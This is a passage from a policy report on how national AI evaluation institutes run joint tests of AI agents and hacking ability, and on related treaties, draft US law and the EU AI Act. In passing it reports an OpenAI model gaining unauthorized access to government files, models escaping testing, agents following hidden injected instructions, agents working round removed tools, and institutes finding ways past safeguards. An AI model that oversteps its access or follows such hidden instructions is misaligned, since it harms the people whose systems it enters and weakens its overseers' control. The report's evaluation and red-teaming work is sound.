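| | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open) |
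|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Range across languages | 33–57% | 14–35% |

Pass rates were low, but a failure didn't always mean that an agent had done something dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request, and it could fail a vague request because it couldn't operate its tools. An agent that couldn't open a file could therefore get the same mark as one that leaked a customer's bank details. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

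Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. When the user's request was innocent, both models did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers concluded that the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. France recommended examining each type of task separately, which is right because a single average hides whether an agent was safe through good judgment or incompetence.

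Small differences between languages also mean little. With 156 tasks and a single run, each pass rate has a margin of error of up to about eight points. Even the English result for Model A is 57% in the report's Canadian chapter and 60% in its French one, perhaps because the two teams treated unscorable responses differently.

Translation was harder than in the language exercise because the testers had to translate software as well as sentences. If a translator changed a person's name in the request but not in the simulated address book, the agent couldn't find the person. Some of these mismatches remained in the tests and caused tools to fail. In at least seven English cases, an agent also seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated.

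Judging agents proved harder than judging conversations. This time the testers used two judge models. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case a judge's output described an agent starting a harmful task but classified the result as an outright refusal. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the reviewers, so institutes can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

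Singapore fixed one problem from the language exercise by keeping the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheet. France tried to improve the judges' instructions by removing the step where they had to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew.

### Which settings changed the hacking scores

The UK led the other set of agent tests, which provides the Network's best evidence on how settings affect a score. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute tested two open models on 40 exercises from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The US did not take part, but the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI wrote. They started with ten attempts per exercise and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

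| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Harder exercises (Cybench instead of Intercode) | Model E's success rate fell from about 68% to 11%, and Model F's from 57% to 8% |
| More randomness in the output (temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15) | Model E's Intercode score fell by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Twice the token limit | Almost none |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
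| No Python tool, or no command-line tool | Slightly lower scores and much higher token use |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little extra precision |

The choice of tasks affected scores far more than any setting did, so two institutes that agree on every setting but pick different tasks could get very different scores. Removing a tool had only a small effect, but this result is less informative than it looks because the testers removed only the direct way of calling the programs. The programs were still on the computer, and the agents found other ways to use them, such as running command-line instructions from inside Python.

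The result on token limits may not apply to newer models. Model E reached the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit barely helped because the model was mostly repeating itself. UK AISI has since found that the newest models gain the most from larger budgets. Seah and colleagues anticipated this and recommended checking where extra tokens stop helping before each evaluation.

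Temperature also needs checking for each model. Model F's other settings limited how varied its output could be, which may explain why it was less sensitive to temperature. The report's key findings place the performance drop in Model F, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results show it in Model E.

Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the 79 Intercode exercises, and Model F had similarly mixed results for 45. A single attempt would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can solve a particular exercise, though the average across all 79 might be fairly stable.

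The testers also read transcripts and found faults in the exercises. One prompt gave the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and the error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another exercise on every attempt, probably because the simulated computer couldn't download a file that was available online. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's.

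The exercises were still solvable, and a better model might have found a way around the faults. But faults like these can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and would do so at every institute that used the same files. A shared protocol should therefore include a check that a person or a stronger model can complete each task in the same environment as the tested model.

### How closely the institutes agree

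The exercises show that institutes in several countries can follow one protocol, but they provide little evidence that different institutes get the same result. The pilot's two comparisons appear to be the only published ones of several institutes' scores on the same test. After the corrections, the three scores on the mathematics test were within 1.6 points of each other. On the reading test, where each team wrote its own prompt, the scores differed by up to 9.4 points.

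Later exercises offered more chances to compare institutes' results. Japan and Australia each reran the February 2025 tests in one language to see whether a different computing setup mattered, but the main findings don't include a comparison of their scores with Singapore's. In the agent hacking tests, three institutes began with a common baseline to check that their setups matched, but the report on those tests gives results by model, not by institute.

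Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. They found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent tests, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments, which were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or lacked the means to do more.

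Dividing the work this way is efficient, but it makes errors harder to catch. The pilot exposed the fault in Singapore's setup because two other teams had run the same test. If Singapore alone had run the model and sent its scores to nine partners, all ten institutes might have accepted the 89.9% score.

The Network could fix this with little extra work. In each future exercise, two institutes could run the same 50 tasks without seeing each other's results, then publish both scores before they start debugging. Those scores would show how much an outsider should trust a result from a single institute, and comparing them with the corrected scores would show how much of the difference came from mistakes.

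### American and British tests of commercial models

In October 2024, the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Each institute ran its own tests, which UK AISI described as "separate but complementary", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* nevertheless calls this a joint evaluation.

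| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions about practical research | Tested the model but withheld the findings |
| Hacking | The public Cybench exercises | Tasks on finding software flaws, working inside networks and planning attacks |
| Software and AI development | A public benchmark, MLAgentBench | Software, AI development and general reasoning tasks for agents |
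| Safeguards | Harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection | Known methods of getting around safeguards, including attacks on agents |

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) shared a working method. They first practiced on a separate set of tasks, corrected any prompts or software that limited the model's performance, and then ran the full tests. In a final review, they still found a few bugs in the scored tasks. They also warned that they had designed their agents mainly around Claude, so small differences between it and OpenAI's models might not be meaningful.

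The biology results show how much software tools can matter. Without them, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With them, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A test without tools would have put the model well below expert level on those questions.

Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, in time for the company to act on them. In their account of the process, they don't mention any changes Anthropic made. They also warned against taking the results as an indication that the model was safe or suitable for release, since they had tested a few subjects for a limited time and real users would probably find better techniques.

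The institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This time the report covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The institutes again ran separate evaluations and published them in one document.

Later work on safeguards led to changes. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. It also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that the two institutes had found ways around its safeguards, and that one of these led it to redesign part of them. These are the companies' own accounts, but unlike the 2024 reports, they describe specific repairs.

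A specific flaw is also easier to act on than a capability score. If a tester shows that a particular trick defeats a safeguard, the developer can reproduce the trick and block it without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the model is overall. The two institutes don't need identical methods for this, and different methods may help because they find different flaws.

A test that could delay a release needs much closer agreement among the institutes. They would also have to set the danger threshold beforehand, which they did not attempt in any of the Network's exercises.

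The institutes have published least on the risks where agreement would matter most. None of the Network's three exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The Network's hacking tests mostly used public exercises that are far simpler than an attack on a defended company. In the Claude test, the UK published nothing on biology, so outsiders can't tell whether its findings matched the American ones.

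Even if such tests stay secret, the institutes could disclose how closely their results agree. For example, CAISI and UK AISI could run the same 50 confidential biology tasks and announce only the difference between their scores, such as four points. An attacker would learn nothing useful, and other governments would know how much to trust a result from one of the institutes.

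## Agreements between allied governments on AI evaluation

Allied governments cooperate on AI testing through summit declarations, memoranda and a voluntary network of institutes. None of these requires a government to run tests, share its results or accept results from abroad. The work continues only while the governments stay interested and the few American companies that make most of the leading models let foreign officials test those models.

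### The Network and what it agreed in 2026

Britain and the United States set up their institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Network grew out of that agreement and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

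In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change and the UK's appointment as coordinator. The new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science, and is arguably more accurate because the Network has never ruled on whether a model is safe.

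The Network's two leading members, the UK and the US, describe its purpose differently. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presents the Network as a way to build public trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI aims to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both governments can support better statistics for their own reasons, but they could easily disagree about which members to admit.

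The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, lists points on which the members agree. They agree that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, read samples of the transcripts and give a margin of error. Testers should also report each test separately and state the main findings in words a policymaker can follow.

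The members also had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, or how closely institutes should follow a common report template. The template matters because if the British report gives the computing budget and the Japanese one doesn't, a third government can't tell why their scores differ.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document in July, when it met in Seoul. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has since published the guidance as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It is meant for organizations that assess models for governments and businesses, mainly private testing firms. Based on a lesson from the Network's joint exercises, it advises testers who use an AI model as a grader to check the model's verdicts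 against human ones on a representative sample. Members have not committed to following the guidance.

The members plan to work next on tests of AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They will need to work faster, because if ten governments had to agree on every task in a hacking test, the test could be too easy for new models before anyone used it. The institute recently spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported. The Network also took about five months to get from its February list to its July guidance.

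### Agreements between pairs of governments

Two governments can agree faster than ten, and they can cover subjects that the whole Network can't discuss openly.

| Date | Partners | Agreement | What it covers on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | US and UK | Memorandum of understanding | Common testing methods, at least one joint test of a public model, possible staff exchanges |
| September 2025 | US and UK | Tech Prosperity Deal | Work between CAISI and UK AISI on measurement and standards |
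| October 2025 | US and Japan; US and South Korea | Two separate technology deals | Work between CAISI and each partner's institute on best practices |
| October 2026 | UK and Canada | Renewed AI security partnership | Regular exchanges on methods; possible coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges |
| November 2026 | UK and Norway | Statement of intent | Sharing of good practice in security, testing and evaluation |

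The 2024 memorandum produced the clearest results. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that year, and they were still finding flaws in American companies' safeguards in 2025, after the US president had changed and both institutes had been renamed.

The US paused the Tech Prosperity Deal, which also covered quantum computing and nuclear energy, within three months for reasons unrelated to testing. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, its tax on digital services and its food standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The two sides agreed to continue negotiating in January 2026.

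The pause does not seem to have stopped the institutes from working together. Both stayed in the Network, which published its list of agreed points two months later and its guidance in July. Putting AI testing in the same package as beef and taxes is still a mistake, because it lets either government use the testing as a bargaining chip. A short separate agreement between the institutes would be safer, even if it attracted less attention than a $40 billion deal signed on a state visit. The deals with Japan and South Korea carry a similar risk because they also put AI testing in a wider technology package.

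Britain's newest agreements don't involve the United States. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries to work on security standards that each could recognize, and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It commits them only to exploring coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* is even looser, but it brings in a country outside the Network. Neither agreement can give the British institute what it needs most, which is access to the American models it most wants to test.

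### Section 411 of the June draft

Congress has considered putting this kind of cooperation into law. Section 411 of the Great American AI Act draft (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would require the Secretary of Energy and the director of NIST to jointly lead American work on international technical standards for AI and to "seek to form alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments.

The coalitions would have seven tasks, most of which concern trade and technology more than danger. They would support standards led by private companies, encourage international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States, and promote approaches to governance that counter foreign adversaries. Members would cooperate on research, build channels between governments and protect sensitive technology. The task closest to catastrophic risk is identifying good practices for securing AI models against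 hackers.

Section 411 doesn't mention joint tests of models, shared results or warnings about dangerous abilities. It also doesn't mention CAISI, which represents the United States in the Network. It has no deadline and no dedicated funding. A government could comply with it by promoting American standards abroad, without comparing any test results with an ally's.

To join, a country would need to be highly advanced in science and technology. It would also have to support the World Trade Organization's principles for making standards, such as openness and decisions by consensus. The US would have to be satisfied with the country's intellectual property protection, safety standards and approach to managing risk, and the country would need to develop and coordinate export controls and research security measures. Britain and Japan would probably qualify easily. Kenya, a founding member of the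 Network, might not meet the first requirement, though the section allows separate work with emerging economies.

The draft is unclear about who would be in charge of the coalitions. One subsection directs the Energy Secretary and the NIST director to seek them. Another describes the Secretaries of Commerce and State as forming them and directs those two to consult the Energy Secretary. The NIST director is not among the four officials who would write the membership criteria.

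China could not join the coalition unless the US Trade Representative found, in a regular report to Congress, that China had kept the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Four officials would then have to report on whether a coalition with China served national security, what technology might leak, how they would handle human rights concerns and whether they could monitor China's compliance with its promises.

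Those last questions are sensible, but the first requirement, which relies on the trade report, has little to do with AI. China could run the world's most careful testing program and still be excluded for its industrial subsidies, or it could meet the requirement by settling its trade disputes without testing any models. A better rule would leave out the trade report and start with the four officials' questions.

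The fate of section 411 is uncertain. The House Science Committee approved a group of AI bills on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes ten of them, but none as dealing with international coalitions. The sponsors may have placed section 411 inside one of those bills, sent it to another committee or dropped it. If it is in a pending bill, it will lapse with that bill in early January unless Congress acts first.

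One of the ten bills would still affect cooperation by writing CAISI into law and authorizing $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it so that Congress could settle the figure later. An American office with enough staff to run joint tests would probably do more for allied cooperation than section 411.

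### Seventeen days without access

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. As *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, the institute depends on developers' goodwill. This fall, it turned out to depend on the White House's goodwill as well.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to ensure the models were secure before partners received them. Bloomberg had already reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its latest version of Mythos or explained why.

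Reviewing the models in Washington first could end British testing in practice. Suppose an American review takes 30 days and a British one takes 14. The company would wait 30 days to release its model if both reviews ran at once, but 44 if the British had to go second. Because the British test is voluntary, a company competing to release first would be tempted to skip it.

The administration reversed its position 17 days later, after Narayan lobbied for the change. UK AISI has since tested OpenAI's newest models. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

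The Commerce Department's June ban on foreign nationals using two Anthropic models would, on its face, have covered the staff of every allied institute. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) note in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department reserved the right to revisit the question when it lifted the controls.

Parliament could require companies to give UK AISI early access to any model they sell in Britain. That would help if a company were reluctant, but not if the US government forbade it to share the model. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might also launch later in Britain. It would be more useful for the US government to promise that allied institutes may test a model at the same time as CAISI, and that it will give reasons and an end date if it ever suspends their access. Such a promise wouldn't bind a determined president, but it would make a quiet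 request to two companies harder to defend.

### Secrets and unequal resources

Even with access, institutes can't share everything with each other. The US test for dangerous hacking capabilities is classified, so an ally may learn that a model crossed the threshold without learning what the threshold is. Four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes and already have channels for sharing classified information. The other six, including France, Japan and South Korea, would need separate arrangements. A warning about a bioweapon risk could therefore reach Canada the same day but take much longer to reach Japan.

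In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute proposes that evaluators publish enough for readers to understand, trust and use a result. They would withhold sensitive datasets on weapons and hacking, and techniques for defeating safeguards. This rule works for the public, but an allied institute that wants to repeat a test needs the withheld details. Institutes will therefore need a second, confidential report for partners who can protect it.

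A company that lets British officials test an unreleased model may also not want French officials to see the results, because France is home to Mistral, a competitor. The test record could reveal what the model does well and when the company plans to release it. The simplest remedy is to ask the company before testing starts which partners may see the scores and which may see the full logs. Some companies will refuse to share the logs, but a score with a margin of error reveals very little.

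Funding is the other source of inequality among members. Britain is giving UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over five years, the annual increase alone would be more than twice the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026. Members with far less money can do little to check the results that richer institutes send them.

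In published advice, France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with a light test. This approach suits the smaller members. A country with five testers shouldn't try to copy the British program, but it could rerun a random tenth of the tasks from a larger partner's test. That would cost roughly a tenth as much as the full test and might still expose a faulty setup.

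### Allies only, or China as well

In the argument over membership, Section 411 and CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence both support working only with allies. The case for this depends mainly on secrecy. A good report on a dangerous model describes the attacks the model can carry out and the tricks that defeat its safeguards. Governments that already trust each other with intelligence can exchange such a report, but a rival might use it. Evaluation methods can also help a competitor, because getting a model's best performance in a test is similar to improving the product.

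According to Saxena, Rep. Sam Liccardo (D-Calif.) plans a bill that would let American AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety metrics, testing protocols and ways to verify compliance. Liccardo says the objection he hears to safety rules is competition with China, which makes talking to China part of the safety question. His argument is a good one, because American companies would lose less of their lead under American rules if Chinese developers ran comparable tests before release.

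Supporters of wider membership also argue that the danger isn't confined to allied countries. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to files on a government website. A Chinese model could do the same to an American agency, and an ally-only group would learn the causes only if China chose to explain them.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October for an international body to set rules for containing models that can hack and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes the gentler step of linking the Network to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which all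 193 member states created. Through the panel, China could help decide what to measure without seeing secret test data.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Those tools would need to show whether a laboratory was using AI to speed up its own research, which is harder to measure than a model's hacking ability. They would also be of limited use if only allies adopted them, because an American company that slowed down would want evidence that its Chinese rivals had slowed down too.

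The British government is seeking a middle position between the two sides. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told business leaders in New York in September that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham now hopes for an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, which includes China. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could act as an honest broker on technical subjects such as verification, because neither AI superpower controls it. Their argument is weakened by the institute's need for Washington's consent to see the most important models.

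The US and China discussed AI risk at formal talks in Geneva in May 2024. They could resume with a joint testing exercise, which would require very little trust because the Network's guidance is already public and companies in both countries have released model weights. An American and a Chinese team could each run the same public test on one American and one Chinese open-weight model, then exchange scores and logs, as the US, UK and Singapore did in 2024. Each side could check whether the other's results were credible without revealing any secrets.

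If that went well, the next step could be to agree on a common definition of a serious incident and a contact to call when a model escapes. The biology tasks, hacking tools and methods for defeating safeguards should be shared only among allies. Section 411 as drafted would rule out a formal coalition even for the first step, although it would still let Americans participate alongside Chinese experts in international standards bodies.

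## How a shared test result could count under different countries' laws

Even when institutes in two countries run the same test and get the same score, neither government has to accept the other's result. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a company selling a frontier model in both the United States and the European Union would have to report on the same dangers to each in a different form, and might pay for some tests twice.

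### From a method to a legal effect

A shared test gains legal force in stages. Testers agree on a method, and a standards body publishes a fixed version that laws and contracts can cite. A legislature or regulator then gives that version legal effect, for example by deciding that a developer that follows it has met a duty to evaluate. Somebody also has to check the testers, because a good method gives bad results when applied carelessly. Finally, one government agrees to treat results from another country's approved testers like those from its own testers.

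| Stage | Position for frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common method | The Network has published guidance on automated tests, but not on tests of AI agents |
| Published standard | General standards on managing and testing AI, but little on dangerous capabilities |
| Law that refers to it | The EU has a code of practice under its AI Act; the FRONTIER Act would refer to accepted methods only loosely |
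| Approved testers | The EU is developing requirements; the US has only a proposal to license verifiers |
| Acceptance abroad | No general arrangement |

### ISO/IEC standards and the Hiroshima reports

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can be certified under it without anyone measuring how well its models can hack. The committee's 42119 series covers testing, but for AI systems in general.

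The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that evaluations of frontier AI capabilities lack technical standards. As a result, assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

ISO/IEC 17025, an older standard, may be more useful at first. It sets requirements for all kinds of testing laboratories, covering staff competence, records and the uncertainty of results. Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognize each other's decisions under it. An AI testing firm could seek the same accreditation, but the inspectors would need to know what a competent AI evaluation looks like.

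Under the looser Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers.

The OECD's reporting framework doesn't prescribe a test, so readers can learn that two companies both check their models for hacking ability, but not which model is better at hacking. The OECD could make the reports much more useful, without requiring a treaty, by adding fields for the protocol, model version, score and margin of error.

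### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models and reduce the "systemic risks" those models pose. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, test models, require fixes, and fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall.

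Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

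The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as giving signatories a "presumption of conformity". Under the AI Act, the formal presumption comes from European harmonized standards, so an ISO/IEC testing standard would need European adoption before it could have that effect.

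Signatories to the safety chapter promise to run at least "state-of-the-art" evaluations. They must also define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin and hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Each signatory chooses its own tiers, much as a company would choose its thresholds under the FRONTIER Act.

They must also bring in independent external evaluators unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, was still seeking advice on evaluators' qualifications and independence this summer.

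The EU has begun enforcing its AI Act gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

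In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the office was investigating incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the office won't apply the rules to a model during testing unless it escapes and affects the EU market. Companies may challenge that reading in court, and if they win, an incident like the Hugging Face breach could fall outside the Act.

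The office can test a model itself if it needs to investigate a systemic risk or if a company's answers are insufficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office demand model weights, source code and the same access that the company's employees have. The office can also make the company switch off logging that would record the test, which would help protect secret tasks.

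### Openings for a shared test

Three provisions of the EU code could help a shared test result count. Companies may be able to rely on international standards that cover the code's requirements. The code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and doesn't make them repeat assessments that are still appropriate. It also directs companies to take account of information from bodies such as the Network when they identify risks, if the AI Office has endorsed those bodies for that purpose. None of these provisions requires the AI Office to accept a score from CAISI or UK AISI.

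The FRONTIER Act is less specific. A large developer would have to describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" into its framework. The Network's guidance might qualify, but the developer could probably satisfy the clause by explaining that it uses only half of that guidance. The clause also refers to methods "for risk mitigation", so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover methods of measuring risk.

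The provisions on verifiers work better for this, because several license applicants could propose the same international protocol. The bill in the U.S. Congress also directs the Under Secretary to consider relevant best practices when setting minimum requirements for assessments, and it provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licenses. A panel on hacking could recommend that all verifiers use the same protocol.

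The bill has no clause on accepting foreign results. A verifier could use a British test result as evidence, but would remain responsible for its own conclusion. It could also hire a foreign laboratory as a subcontractor, but the laboratory would have to meet the same American rules on conflicts of interest, qualifications and confidentiality. A private laboratory might agree to that, but a foreign government's institute probably wouldn't.

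### One hacking test, three uses

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model with the hypothetical hacking protocol described earlier, in which the model tries to take over an undefended office network. With its safeguards off, the model succeeds in 44% of attempts, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. The model's developer wants to use the result in a US transparency report, a US verifier's assessment and the Model Report that signatories send to the EU AI Office. For the two US uses, suppose also that the FRONTIER Act has become law.

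| | US transparency report | US verifier's assessment | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, with no fixed minimum |
| Test for acceptability | The company's own threshold | Benefits must outweigh the risk | The company's own tiers, with a safety margin |
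| Timing | By release | At least every six months | By release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Full version goes to | Under Secretary | Under Secretary and company | AI Office |
| Public version | Report with redactions | Summary and redacted report | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |

The company could reuse the tasks, logs, scores and human baseline for all three. It should prepare the EU version first because that one needs the most detail. In the Model Report, the company must explain how the evaluator ran and scored the test, how it elicited the model's best performance and how the results compare with human baselines where these exist. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The American transparency report needs only the assessment and its results.

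The same score could lead to different decisions. Suppose the company treats 50% as dangerous in both places. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a safety margin, so the company could report that a model scoring 44% is below its threshold. If it adopted a ten-point margin for the EU, the model would exceed the resulting 40% limit and need the safeguards for that tier.

The verifier needs more than the score. If criminals tried to use the model for 1,000 attacks a year and got past its safeguards 2% of the time, a 44% success rate would mean about nine break-ins:

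1,000 × 0.02 × 0.44 = 8.8

If the safeguards failed 10% of the time, there would be 44 break-ins. The test's margin of error matters much less, because it would only move the first estimate to between seven and ten. The verifier would then have to estimate how many of those break-ins could cause a catastrophe, and weigh that danger against the model's benefits.

The same result could also count differently because the definitions of risk differ. If the model helped criminals rob 400 small companies of $5 million each in separate attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the American threshold. The EU code covers models that significantly lower the barriers to large-scale attacks or help attackers scale them up, so it would probably cover this model.

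The EU filing would probably need the protocol's second run, with the larger computing budget, as well as the first. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the EU code as requiring elicitation that matches what likely attackers could do.

Rules on timing and secrecy would cause practical problems. The EU code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows a company acting in good faith to send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report at once. The FRONTIER Act has no such grace period, but it would let a company delay publication during a confidential launch made for security reasons if the company sent the report to the Under Secretary.

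The EU code lets companies redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. If American officials classified the hacking results, the AI Office might receive a report without its most important results. As a partial remedy, the code mentions running an unclassified stand-in for the classified test. The institutes would have to check that the two tests rank models similarly.

The choice of evaluator could be a problem too. The code requires external evaluators to be financially independent of the company, and an American verifier with only two clients might not meet that requirement. It would also be a doubtful choice for the Commission's own evaluations, because the Commission considers any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

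### The precedent from chemical safety

Governments solved a similar problem for chemicals. Without an agreement, a company selling a pesticide in ten countries might have to repeat the same two-year rat study in each. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which dates from 1981, requires participating governments to accept safety data from one another's laboratories on two conditions. The laboratory must use an OECD test guideline, which sets out the method, and follow the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how it plans, records, checks and stores its work.

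Those principles followed a scandal in the 1970s, when American inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory that tested chemicals for their makers, had produced fraudulent studies. Agreeing on test methods could not have prevented the fraud, because a laboratory can falsely claim to have followed them.

The system therefore relies on inspection. Each participating government inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies, and inspectors from other countries evaluate its inspection program. A government that doubts a foreign study can ask the laboratory's own government to check it. Countries outside the OECD can join after showing that their inspections are good enough, as Brazil and India have. This is a fairer entry test than the trade conditions that section 411 would set for AI coalitions.

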